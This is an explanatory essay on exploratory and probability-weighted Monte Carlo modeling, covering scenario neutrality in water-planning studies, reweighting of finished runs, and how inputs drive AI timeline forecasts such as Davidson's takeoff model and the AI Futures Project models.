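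### Better ways to report the result

Analysts can avoid the problem by reporting the boundary between success and failure, such as the 3.86-month doubling time in the toy model, instead of a count. Muñoz and colleagues did this for water management in the Peruvian Andes, where the data are too scarce to support probability distributions. They ran 12,000 simulations to 2050 and identified the operating ranges in which policies avoid a shortage and conditions that might make the policies fail.

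The boundary of the failing region becomes harder to state as inputs are added. With a dozen inputs, the region may have an irregular shape, and a short rule such as "the plan fails if demand grows by more than 2% a year and rainfall drops by more than 10%" will miss some failures and include some successes. Analysts usually judge the rule by counting runs, but a rule that captures 80% of the failing runs may capture much more or much less than 80% of the probability of failure.

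Another remedy is to state the sampled ranges next to the share. "AI meets the deadline in 9.6% of runs, with doubling times sampled evenly in months from 3 to 12" is clumsy, but a reader who thinks a doubling time of 2.5 months is quite possible can see that the figure excludes it. This takes only one line. It works less well for ten inputs, because nobody can combine ten ranges in their head, and the example of mild 70–30 opinions shows how far off intuition could be.

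Analysts can also give the share under several weightings. In the toy model, the four ways of sampling evenly from 3 to 12 months gave shares from 9.6% to 52.8%, and readers who see all four are unlikely to mistake any one of them for a fact about AI. They might still take the lowest and highest shares as limits on the probability, even though the log-normal belief gave 57%, which is above all four. The list should therefore include at least one distribution that somebody believes, with the reasons for it. Publishing the individual runs would let readers apply their own weights and make it harder for analysts to show only the weightings they like.

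A skeptic can object that none of this will help, because readers will supply probabilities however the results are labeled. Derbyshire and colleagues cite a 1973 observation by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that people use the plausibility of the scenarios that come to mind as a clue to how likely an event is. If that happens automatically, a disclaimer won't prevent it, and the IPCC's experience suggests that disclaimers get dropped when the numbers are repeated.

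The objection is weaker against boundaries than against shares. A city official who learns that the plan fails if rainfall drops by more than 10% still has to judge how likely that drop is, but can ask a climatologist and draw on evidence about rainfall. An official who learns only that the plan fails in 30% of futures already has a number and no reason to ask anyone. If the choice depends on how likely failure is, the analysts could give the boundary first and then their own probability of crossing it, labeled as their opinion.

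## Whether the choice of weights changes the decision

Many planners who explore ranges assume that an official would make the same choice if the probability came from a different analyst. This assumption, called scenario neutrality, is that conclusions do not depend on how scenarios were sampled, as long as the sample is even and wide enough.

The toy model of AI progress provides a counterexample. Sampling doubling times evenly in months led 9.6% of runs to meet the deadline, which is below the agency's 20% threshold for preparing, so the agency would wait. Sampling them evenly in doublings per year raised the share to 29.8%, so the agency would prepare. But an agency with a threshold of 5% would prepare in both cases, and one with a threshold of 60% would wait in both. The weights change the decision only if the threshold lies between the shares they produce. Researchers who study water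 supply and floods have tested how often the choice of weights changes the decision in planning problems.

### Four samples of the Colorado River's future

Hundreds of farms, towns and other users hold rights to water from the Upper Colorado River under the rule of prior appropriation, which serves the oldest rights first. In a dry year, a user with an old right may get a full supply while a neighbor with a newer right gets nothing. The kind of drought an analyst assumes therefore affects which users run short as well as the size of the total shortage.

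In *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, Quinn, Hadjimichael and colleagues (2020) ran the same analysis on four samples of future river conditions:

1. an even sample centered on recent historical conditions;
2. scenarios based on climate projections;
3. scenarios based on reconstructions of river flow in the distant past;
4. an even sample wide enough to span the other three.

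Neither Sample 1 nor Sample 4 uses likelihoods, so an analyst could call either one neutral. For each sample, the researchers calculated how much each input contributed to the variation in users' shortages and ranked the users by how robust their supply was. Both the important inputs and the ranking differed between samples.

Planners use such results to decide which conditions to monitor, so that they can change policy when a critical one changes. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that both this choice and the distribution of shortages among users could vary starkly with the sample.

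In the toy model, for example, varying the doubling time from 3 to 12 months moves the target date by about 56 months. Varying the current time horizon from 12 to 62 hours moves it by only about 9 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months. An analyst would conclude that better data on doubling times should come first. But if the plausible range for the doubling time were only 3.4 to 3.8 months, varying it would move the date by 2.5 months, and the current horizon would be the more important input.

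Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke (2017), in *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions*, cite a test on a crop model in which uncertainty about the input distributions changed which inputs were most important in 22% of cases. They also note that if raising an input always moves the output in the same direction, the estimated trend has that direction under every distribution. For example, a longer doubling time always delays the target, whatever an analyst believes about doubling times.

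Related work on the Colorado found the same sensitivity. A conference abstract, *The deep uncertainties of designing scenarios to assess vulnerabilities under deep uncertainty* (2019), describes five samples and more than 100 water users, and concludes that designing the scenarios is "itself deeply uncertain". A later talk, *Evaluating the consistency of inferred multi-actor vulnerabilities to agricultural water shortages* (2021), compared two stories about a drier climate, one in which farmers need more water for irrigation and another in which demand for irrigation falls because some users lease their rights to others. The choice of story changed which users were found to be robust. An even sample that treats climate and demand as independent would represent neither story, because both stories link demand to climate.

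Eos reports that Quinn and colleagues recommend planners work with several competing hypotheses, since nobody can know which scenarios are most plausible. Their results are strong evidence against scenario neutrality for diagnosing who is vulnerable and why, but weaker evidence about choosing between policies, because the rankings that changed were of water users.

### A reservoir in Ethiopia

In *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*, Reis and Shortridge (2020) studied a choice between designs for a reservoir system in Ethiopia. They drew climate inputs and two economic inputs from uniform and normal (bell-curve) distributions, each with and without an extended range. They judged each design by how much of farmers' water demand it would meet and by its net present value (future benefits minus costs, discounted for delay).

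The extended distributions gave lower robustness scores. The choice of distribution also affected which conditions the analysis identified as dangerous for the most robust design. Reis and Shortridge recommend that exploratory modelers sample uniformly over extended ranges.

Sampling over wider ranges is a good way to find failures, but it doesn't make the resulting score more accurate as a probability. If a design succeeds in 80% of runs over a narrow range and 60% over a wide one, its actual chance of failing is still the same.

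### A lake where the rankings held

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, found a case closer to what scenario neutrality predicts. They used the Lake Problem, a made-up planning exercise common in this field, in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year for 100 years. Releasing more helps the economy, but too much can push the lake past a tipping point.

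The town doesn't know five inputs, including how much pollution arrives naturally and how fast the lake removes it. McPhail and colleagues kept the box of plausible values fixed and spread scenarios through it in three ways:

- evenly through the whole box;
- in clusters around four contrasting futures, much as climate studies often use a few emissions pathways;
- in a targeted way that lines the inputs up from best to worst, so that the worst values occur together.

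They created 18,000 scenarios, grouped into 300 sets of 20 to 100, and tested 4,611 pollution plans in every scenario. They measured each plan's economic benefit, its highest phosphorus level, and how often it kept pollution below the critical threshold. They summarized each plan's results with 11 measures of robustness, such as its average result, its worst result, and the share of scenarios in which it was acceptable.

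The robustness values often differed by more than 10% depending on how the scenarios were spread. Clustered scenarios gave values furthest from those of the other two methods because they missed some levels of performance entirely. The number of scenarios mattered less than where they were placed. Values for economic benefit were more stable than those for pollution, because benefit changes smoothly across the box while pollution jumps at the tipping point.

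The rankings of the plans hardly changed. To compare two rankings, McPhail and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of plans and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. If there are no ties,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. Tau was strongly positive for most measures of robustness, with exceptions that included measures of how lopsided or peaked the results were. Ranking plans by their best result was also unstable when reliability was the goal, because almost every plan had perfect reliability in at least one favorable scenario, so most were tied.

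Even with a high tau, the choice of weights could change which plan the town picks. The 4,611 plans form about 10.6 million pairs, so a tau of 0.9 would leave about 530,000 pairs in opposite order, and some of those could be among the top plans, where the town will choose. The rankings also covered only one goal at a time. A town that has to trade economic benefit against pollution needs to know how much cleaner the lake would be under each plan, and the choice of weights did change those values.

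McPhail and colleagues expect their method to work elsewhere but warn that their results are probably specific to this case. The best choice did change in an earlier airport-planning experiment they cite, where a fixed plan performed better than an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, and worse when they covered a wide range.

### Why scores move more than rankings

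These studies disagree partly because the researchers changed different things. McPhail and colleagues changed where scenarios fell within fixed ranges. Reis and Shortridge extended the ranges, and Quinn and colleagues changed both the ranges and the relationships between inputs.

The rest comes from how rankings work. Suppose an analyst scores two options, A and B, by the probability that each meets a target. Futures in which both succeed add the same amount to both scores, and futures in which both fail add nothing to either, so

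P(A succeeds) − P(B succeeds) = P(only A succeeds) − P(only B succeeds).

The ranking of two options depends only on the futures in which one succeeds and the other fails. Suppose option A succeeds in 700 of 1,000 runs and option B in 600. The analyst then widens a range, which adds 500 severe droughts in which both options fail. Their scores drop to 47% and 40%, but A still ranks first. If B alone had survived 200 of those droughts, its score would be 53% and it would overtake A.

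This is probably why the lake rankings were stable. A plan that releases less pollution every year should leave less phosphorus in the lake whatever the natural inputs are, and if one plan does better than another in every scenario, no set of weights can reverse their ranking. The weights can matter when comparing an adaptive airport plan with a fixed one, because each does better under some levels of demand.

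Before arguing about distributions, an analyst can therefore count the runs in which only one option succeeds. If the same option succeeds in all of those runs, weighting the sampled futures differently cannot change the choice. If each option succeeds alone in some runs, the analyst can describe the inputs that lead to each result and ask which are more likely.

### Giving finished runs new weights

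Reis and Shortridge repeated their analysis for each distribution, which takes a long time if a model is slow. Reweighting avoids rerunning the model by giving finished runs new weights so that the ensemble represents a chosen probability distribution.

Iman, Conover and Campbell described a version of this idea in 1980, in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste*. Their models of buried nuclear waste could take several hours per run, so an analyst might have only 50 to 100 runs. They wanted to see how the results would change under different beliefs about the inputs without rerunning the model.

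The procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the inputs xᵢ and the result of every finished run i.
2. Write down the density h from which the inputs were sampled, and the density f that expresses somebody's belief.
3. Give each run the weight wᵢ = f(xᵢ) / h(xᵢ).
4. Average the results using those weights.

The division corrects for how densely the sample covers each part of the box. If a region contains twice as many runs as it would under the believed distribution, each of those runs gets a weight of 1/2.

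In the toy model, sampling uniformly from 3 to 12 months gives a density of 1/9, or about 0.111, per month. The believed distribution is log-normal, with a median of 3.6 months and a log standard deviation of 0.4.

| Doubling time | Density under the belief | Density of the sample | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.300 | 0.111 | 2.70 |
| 4 months | 0.241 | 0.111 | 2.17 |
| 6 months | 0.074 | 0.111 | 0.66 |
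| 12 months | 0.0009 | 0.111 | 0.008 |

Let oᵢ be 1 if AI meets the deadline in run i and 0 if it doesn't. The analyst can then estimate the probability of meeting the deadline in two ways:

unnormalized: (1/n) × Σ wᵢoᵢ

normalized: Σ wᵢoᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The normalized version always produces probabilities that add up to 1. Here it gives about a 36% chance of meeting the deadline, compared with 57% under the belief itself. No run has a doubling time below 3 months, so no weight can represent the 32% probability of that range under the belief. Normalizing spreads that 32% over the existing runs, most of which miss the deadline.

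The unnormalized weights should average close to 1 if the sample covers every value that has probability under the belief, but here they average only about 0.67. The remaining 0.33 is probability outside the box. Runs that meet the deadline account for 25 percentage points and runs that miss it for 43, leaving 33 unaccounted for (the total is 101 because of rounding). The probability of meeting the deadline under this belief must therefore lie between 25% and 57%, depending on what happens outside the box. In this model, every doubling time below 3 months meets the deadline, so the probability is at the top of that range.

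Iman and colleagues noted that their raw weighted totals could be above or below 1, and that rescaling them to 1 could introduce bias. They also warned that excluding a region of possible inputs severely limits what anyone can say about probabilities. An analyst should therefore check the average weight before normalizing, because normalizing makes it exactly 1.

Reweighting removes the effect of the scale, which implicitly weighted the original sample. After normalized reweighting to the same belief, runs spaced evenly in months and runs spaced evenly in doublings per year both give 36%.

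### How many runs the weights leave

Reweighting also makes the estimate noisier, because runs with tiny weights contribute almost nothing. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size is n if all n weights are equal and 1 if one run has all the weight. In the toy model, 10,000 runs spaced evenly in months have an effective sample size of about 3,900 under the log-normal belief, so the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 3,900 runs drawn from the belief within the same range. Spacing the runs evenly in doublings per year puts more of them where the belief assigns high probability, which raises the effective sample size to about 8,400.

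Neither figure shows that a third of the analyst's probability lies outside the sampled ranges. The analyst needs the average weight to measure how much of the probability those ranges cover, and the effective sample size to measure noise among the runs.

The loss grows quickly with the number of inputs. For the person with mild 70–30 opinions about ten inputs, 10,000 runs have an effective sample size of about 2,300. If the beliefs about all ten inputs were as concentrated as the log-normal one, matching a single run drawn from those beliefs would take roughly 13,000 evenly spread runs, and the analyst would have to run the model again with a better-placed sample.

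These limits are another reason, besides finding failures, to use the wide ranges that Reis and Shortridge recommend. Reweighting can give an unlikely run almost no influence, but it can't add runs that are missing from the sample. A wide, even sample lets an analyst test many beliefs afterward, including several of the competing hypotheses that Quinn and colleagues want planners to consider. It works less well for hypotheses that tie inputs closely together, because few runs will have the right combinations when inputs are drawn independently.

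### Fifteen beliefs about levees on the Po

Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022), in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, used reweighting to test scenario neutrality on about 115 kilometers of the Po River in northern Italy. They considered a flood with a 0.2% annual chance, larger than the levees were designed to withstand.

The deep uncertainty was how high the water has to rise before a levee breaks. Engineers can estimate this from a levee's soil and structure, but they may not have good data everywhere, and levees sometimes fail unexpectedly. In January 2014, a levee on the Secchia, a tributary of the Po, failed during a minor flood because animals had burrowed into it.

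Ciullo and colleagues divided the levees into 52 stretches and ran the model 4,500 times. For each stretch, they sampled the breaking level evenly between the top of the levee and 2 meters below it. They compared doing nothing, raising the levees at seven critical stretches, and strengthening the levees at those stretches so that water could spill over without breaking them. They defined an option's robustness as the probability that flood damage in an area would stay below a threshold, which they set so that doing nothing would meet it in about 75% of the evenly sampled runs.

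They then reweighted the runs to match 15 different beliefs. Each was a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 meters, and the centers ran from 0.6 to 1.3 meters below the top of the levee in steps of 5 centimeters. The table gives the results for the five areas that flooded.

| Area | Robustness under even sampling | Best option under the 15 beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| cros_seccB | Strengthen 100%, raise 80%, do nothing 74% | Always strengthen, with the whole ranking unchanged |
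| ogli_mincB | Strengthen 81%, raise 75%, do nothing 75% | Always raise |
| cros_seccC | Raise 79%, do nothing 74%, strengthen 69% | Always raise |
| ogli_mincC | Raise 76%, do nothing 74%, strengthen 62% | Raise if levees are weak, do nothing if they are stronger |
| secc_panaA | Do nothing 74%, raise 72%, strengthen 66% | Raise if levees are weak, do nothing if they are stronger |

Strengthening can rank last because a levee that holds keeps water in the river, which may then flood the opposite bank or places downstream.

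In cros_seccB, strengthening succeeded in every sampled run, so no reweighting of those runs could lower its score. In ogli_mincC and secc_panaA, the two leading options were only 2 percentage points apart, and a modest change in belief reversed their order. Ciullo and colleagues can tell planners which belief reverses the order, and the planners can then inspect the levees to check whether that belief is reasonable. Lempert and colleagues applied threshold odds to Safety Valve for the same purpose.

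The result for ogli_mincB is the hardest to reconcile with scenario neutrality. Strengthening led by 6 points under even sampling but ranked first under none of the 15 beliefs. Someone who thought all breaking levels equally likely would still rank it first, but all 15 beliefs give little weight to levees that break very near the top or nearly 2 meters below it. Strengthening presumably owes its lead to those cases, which an even sample includes as often as any others.

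By the formula above, applying one of these bell curves to a single stretch reduces the effective sample size from 4,500 runs to about 2,400, and applying it to two stretches reduces it to about 1,300. Applying it independently to all 52 stretches would leave almost all the weight on one run. The rankings are therefore dependable only if the weights are limited to the few stretches that matter for each area. The study's search for dangerous conditions identified one or two such stretches per area.

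### How high to raise a house

In *A Subjective Bayesian Framework for Synthesizing Deep Uncertainties in Climate Risk Management*, Doss-Gollin and Keller reweight runs for the smaller decision of how far to raise a hypothetical house in Norfolk, Virginia, if at all. The house is worth $200,000 and sits 1 foot below the level of a flood with a 1% chance each year. The owner can raise it by up to 12 feet and expects it to last 70 years.

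Doss-Gollin and Keller used sea-level projections from four physical models, each run under four emissions scenarios. Under the most pessimistic of the 16 combinations, the cheapest choice over the life of the house is to raise it by 6 feet, which costs 73% of the house's value and avoids expected damage worth more than 150% of that value. Under the most optimistic combination, raising it by 6 feet avoids expected damage worth less than 50% of the house's value, so the owner should do nothing.

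They then pooled the runs and reweighted them to match each of three beliefs about how much the sea will rise at Norfolk between 2022 and 2100. They chose these beliefs to illustrate the method, not to represent a scientific consensus.

| Belief about sea-level rise | Median | Middle 95% of the distribution | Benefit of raising the house 6 feet, per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.7 feet | 0.1 to 2.6 feet | About $0.70 |
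| Uncertain | 1.8 feet | 0.2 to 6.4 feet | Nearly $1 |
| Rapid | 4.0 feet | 1.1 to 10.0 feet | About $1.25 |

(The last figure may be slightly low. They also report that raising the house avoids damage worth more than 100% of its value under the rapid belief, which would be a benefit of at least $1.37 per dollar.)

Whether to raise the house therefore depends on the weights. But raising it by only a foot or two is a bad idea under all three beliefs about how fast the sea will rise, because the owner pays the large fixed cost of lifting a house and gets little protection. Doss-Gollin and Keller recommend raising it by about 4 to 6 feet or not at all.

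They also added up the weight that each belief gives to each physical model and emissions scenario. The rapid belief relies mostly on one model in which Antarctic ice is lost quickly, especially under the highest emissions scenario, which some researchers consider unlikely given current policy. An owner inclined toward the rapid belief can see that choosing it also means relying on that model and scenario.

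They calculate weights slightly differently from the density-ratio method. They sort the runs by sea-level rise and give each run the probability that the belief assigns to the interval around it, which ends halfway to the neighboring run on each side. The lowest and highest runs also get the probability of all values beyond them. The weights therefore always add up to 1, even if the sample doesn't cover the belief's full range.

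In the toy model, this method would assign all of the 32% probability below 3 months to the run with the doubling time nearest 3 months. It would correctly report a 57% chance of meeting the deadline, because shorter doubling times meet it too. But it would treat all of those shorter times as 3 months, so the time by which AI has a 5% chance of reaching the target would come out as 18.6 months instead of 11.6. The effective sample size of the 10,000 runs would drop to about 10, which would at least show the analyst that one run had a third of the weight. Doss-Gollin and Keller suggest checking a histogram of the weights for this kind of problem.

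Sorting the runs also requires reducing each future to one number. Two futures with the same sea level in 2100 can differ in 2060, and the damage to the house depends on the whole path. The paper acknowledges that choosing a suitable summary may be hard for problems with more sources of uncertainty.

### How far the water studies generalize

These studies can't show how often weights change decisions in general, because there are few of them and researchers chose most of them to illustrate or test a method. The lake and the house are invented, and the Po study left out many losses that a real planner would consider, including deaths and damage to anything other than homes. The results do show that an analyst can't assume scenario neutrality without checking.

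Water planners also have information that other modelers lack. On the Po, a levee can't break at a water level below the land it protects, so physics limits the range. River gauges and reconstructions of past flows provide evidence for competing beliefs about drought. Short-term forecasts can supply weights as well. *A Proactive Approach for Short-Term Reservoir Operations* (Wilson, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) considers how methods for deep uncertainty could help reservoir managers use sets of rainfall forecasts, though it describes even those forecasts as deeply uncertain.

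The doubling time in the toy model has no comparable limit, and its 3-month lower end was only a judgment. In fields without physical limits, gaps between the box and people's beliefs are probably more common, so reweighting an existing ensemble will more often give a wrong answer that looks precise.

A wrong probability can still lead to the right decision. For the agency, reweighting the 3-to-12-month sample gives 36% instead of the correct 57% under the belief centered on 3.6 months, and 8% instead of 10% under the belief centered on METR's long-run figure. Both results are too low because of the missing runs, but each is on the same side of the agency's 20% threshold as the correct figure.

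## AI timeline models that weight their inputs

Models used to forecast dates for real AI milestones have many more uncertain inputs than the toy model, and some use probability-weighted Monte Carlo. Two families of these models have public results. Tom Davidson built the first in 2023, and the AI Futures Project has published several models in the second since 2025.

### Davidson's 10,000 samples

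Davidson's report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. Davidson calls this period "takeoff".

The model assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. AGI here means AI that can do practically any cognitive task as well as a professional. The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Better algorithms count as extra computation, so

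effective compute of the largest training run = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

Davidson's best guess was that AGI needs 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of the tasks, but he considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, a four-order increase takes eight years. The full model adds bottlenecks, which slow progress, and AI that helps with AI research, which speeds it up. With every input at its best guess, takeoff lasts about five years.

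The Monte Carlo analysis gave a median takeoff of only about three years, while the best-guess run gave one nearly twice as long. The difference has two causes. First, the inputs are linked, so some combinations are impossible. For example, if AGI needs only slightly more effective compute than the largest training run so far, the gap can't be eight orders of magnitude. Ruling out such combinations lowered the median gap to about 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about four years. Second, in some runs AI research was much easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which shortened the median takeoff by roughly another year.

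Epoch AI, the research group that coded the model, describes two versions of this analysis in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The main version draws 10,000 samples from distributions that reflect Davidson's own beliefs. The "aggressive" version differs only in its distribution for the computation needed to automate all tasks.

| | Davidson's beliefs | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|
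| Median computation needed to train AGI | 10^36 FLOP | 10^31 FLOP |
| Median year in which AI can automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 | 2033 |
| Probability of this before 2030 | About 11% | About 28% |

Changing one distribution moved the median almost ten years earlier and multiplied the probability of full automation before 2030 by about 2.5. An agency that prepares for any event with a probability above 20% would prepare only after this change.

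Changing the equations had a similar effect. Ajeya Cotra's earlier Bio Anchors model estimated when AGI would arrive by using the human brain to estimate the computation needed to train it. Davidson kept its distribution for training requirements but added larger budgets and AI that speeds up AI research. These changes moved the median year for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Sampling a model's inputs would not have revealed that difference, because every run uses the same equations.

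The simulation put the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of takeoff at 0.8, 2.9 and 12.5 years. For a personal forecast, Davidson widened this range by eye to 0.3, 3 and 20 years, partly because the model leaves out sudden jumps in ability and delays in putting AI to use.

Several of the original inputs now look too slow. The first interactive version had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI later estimated about 12-fold. A forecaster who entered the faster growth also cut the training requirement to about 10^32 FLOP, because AI could already do some useful research. With both changes, the model put full automation at around 2030. The aggressive version had changed only the training requirement, so comparing the two analyses would not have shown how much difference faster growth could make.

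### The inputs behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. A separate timelines model supported the story by estimating when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning AI that can do an AI company's coding far faster and more cheaply than its staff.

One of the model's two methods extended METR's time-horizon trend, using an 80% success rate instead of the toy model's 50%. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic supplied the main sets of inputs.

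| Input | Value in the runs |
|---|---|
| Time horizon at the start of 2025 | 15 minutes in every run |
| First doubling time | Log-normal, centered near 4.5 months, with an 80% chance of lying between 2.5 and 9 months |
| Shape of the trend | Roughly 40% probability that doubling times stay constant, and about the same that they shrink |
| How much each doubling time shrinks, if it does | 10% in every run |
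| Time horizon of a superhuman coder | Log-normal, centered on 10 years for Lifland and 1.5 months for Jurkovic |

The model then added a few months for the AI to become cheap, and adjusted for AI speeding up research along the way.

The log-normal distribution for the doubling time has a log standard deviation of about 0.5, which makes it slightly wider than the belief distribution in the toy model. The two entries marked "in every run" are fixed values.

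titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, read the code and published a long criticism in June 2025. It objected that nobody had justified the shrinking curve or varied the 10%, although that figure was among the most influential in the model. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months.

When r is 0.9, this cannot exceed T / 0.1, or ten times the first doubling time. With T at 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in late 2028, regardless of its starting level or the level required for a superhuman coder.

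The table shows how much the 10% matters when the central inputs are put into this formula. It gives the number of months from the start of 2025, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and omitting the adjustment for faster research.

| Each doubling time compared with the last | Months to a horizon of 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Months to a horizon of 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 45 | 73 |
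| 5% shorter | 36 | 51 |
| 10% shorter | 29 | 37 |
| 15% shorter | 24 | 28 |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This difference adds 28 months to the forecast if doubling times are constant, but only eight if each doubling time is 10% shorter than the last. The forecast is therefore much less sensitive to the requirement, one of the model's most disputed inputs, when doubling times shrink.

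A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. According to the formula, this 60-billion-fold reduction delays Lifland's date by about eight months on the shrinking curve and by more than 13 years on the constant one.

titotal also thought that the starting horizon should have had a distribution, because METR's own chart shows error bars around it. Another complaint concerned RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks used in the model's second method. The forecasters had fitted a curve to past scores and then used their own judgment for the date when AI would reach the top score.

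Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied on their own behalf and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They withdrew one of their arguments for shrinking doubling times and agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They wrote that the model would ideally include uncertainty about the curve itself. Lifland's revised version used a probability distribution for the rate at which doubling times shrink.

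They kept the shrinking curve because they expected tasks to stop getting much harder as they get longer. An AI that can do 100 years of work probably needs few new skills to do 1,000 years of it, whereas going from one day to ten may need many. They also defended including influences that nobody has measured, since a model restricted to well-measured ones would omit much of what matters. In the revised model, the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was about 25 to 40%. They thought someone who firmly rejected the shrinking curve should still put that probability above 10%.

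Lifland and Jurkovic are right that omitting acceleration would also be a judgment, since it gives acceleration a probability of zero. But titotal's complaint about fixed inputs is hard to answer. In probability-weighted Monte Carlo, giving an input the same value in every run treats it as certain, and neither forecaster was certain that doubling times would shrink by exactly 10%. The published spread of dates was therefore narrower than their uncertainty.

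One commenter suggested that if a curve depends so heavily on inputs chosen by intuition, it might as well be drawn by hand. Lifland agreed that the number of freely chosen inputs is a reason to distrust the forecast. But writing the inputs down let an outside reader find the weak one and calculate its effect, which nobody could have done with a hand-drawn curve.

### Measurements and guesses in the AI Futures Model

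The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the earlier model in December 2025. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, which can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. Later stages estimate how quickly AI acquires "research taste" (the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments) and how far it can then improve itself.

Only some of the inputs are based on data. METR measured the past time horizons, but the authors had to guess which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They also had to judge whether the trend will keep accelerating, since a few years of measurements fit both a steady trend and a slowly accelerating one. The AI Futures Project calls the inputs without data "intuitive guesses" and lets visitors to its website change them.

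The new model's median date for full automation of coding is about three to five years later than the old model's. Most of the change came from better modeling of how AI speeds up research, which altered the authors' views more than eight months of new evidence did. New equations also moved the forecast by years in the case of Davidson and Bio Anchors.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. These changes moved his median from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. Dividing the required horizon by three removes about 1.6 doublings, which would account for roughly six months of that shift on a steady trend of four months per doubling. Nobody has observed an Automated Coder, so no measurement required the change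 to its time horizon.

By August 2026 the authors had become dissatisfied with time horizons for this purpose, since it isn't clear that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the authors prefer, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1. A simplified version has one equation:

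time to an Automated Coder = doubling time × log2[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. With these inputs, reaching the milestone takes log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings, so the Automated Coder arrives after 21 months, in the spring of 2028.

The evidence for "uplift now" was very mixed. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because programmers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated 4 in a survey, which was probably too high. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives 33 months until an Automated Coder, and an uplift of 4 gives 13. The staff surveys also imply that uplift minus 1 was doubling about every two months, and someone who trusted them completely would forecast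 an Automated Coder in a little over five months. Kokotajlo's figures are a compromise among these sources and the opinions of other researchers, so the distribution reflects how much one person trusts each kind of evidence.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the authors may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simplified model's results before setting the uplift inputs. Rebonato and colleagues' two distributions for carbon prices had a similar weakness.

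### From the model's output to a stated forecast

Like Davidson, the authors treat the simulation as one source of evidence and adjust its output before stating a probability.

| Forecast | Output of the model | Stated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, 2025: median date of a superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland, December 2025: median date of an Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
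| Lifland, December 2025: 90th percentile for the same | 2062 | 2085 |
| Lifland, December 2025: chance of superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder | 43% | 60% |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026: chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
| Halstead, August 2026: chance of the same by January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% |

Most of these changes allow for errors in the model itself, such as a missing equation, which an ensemble that only varies the inputs can't represent. Lifland expected unknown mistakes and shortages of training data to delay the Automated Coder, but thought later progress would be faster because the model leaves out AI that improves chips and factories. Halstead found the model overconfident.

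For each run, Halstead also drew a maximum length for the period from an Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, choosing with equal probability among two years, five years, ten years and no limit. A quarter of the runs also got a minimum of six months, to allow for steps that take time however many AIs work on them. Halstead then reweighted the runs to match the adjusted dates for the Automated Coder, much as Ciullo and colleagues reweighted their levee runs.

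Kokotajlo relied more on the model. When it implied later dates than intuition did in December 2025, Kokotajlo mostly followed it, but gave some weight to a strong feeling that an Automated Coder was less than five years away.

Such adjustments make it harder to trace a stated probability back to its inputs, although the authors publish both the adjusted and unadjusted versions. They also don't always make the forecast more accurate. In December 2025, Lifland was glad to have moved the earlier model's date from 2028 to 2030, because new evidence seemed to favor 2030. Eleven months later, Lifland expected something more powerful to arrive in 2027. If that is right, even the unadjusted date of 2028 was too late.

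### The surprise of November 2026

That change of mind followed a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

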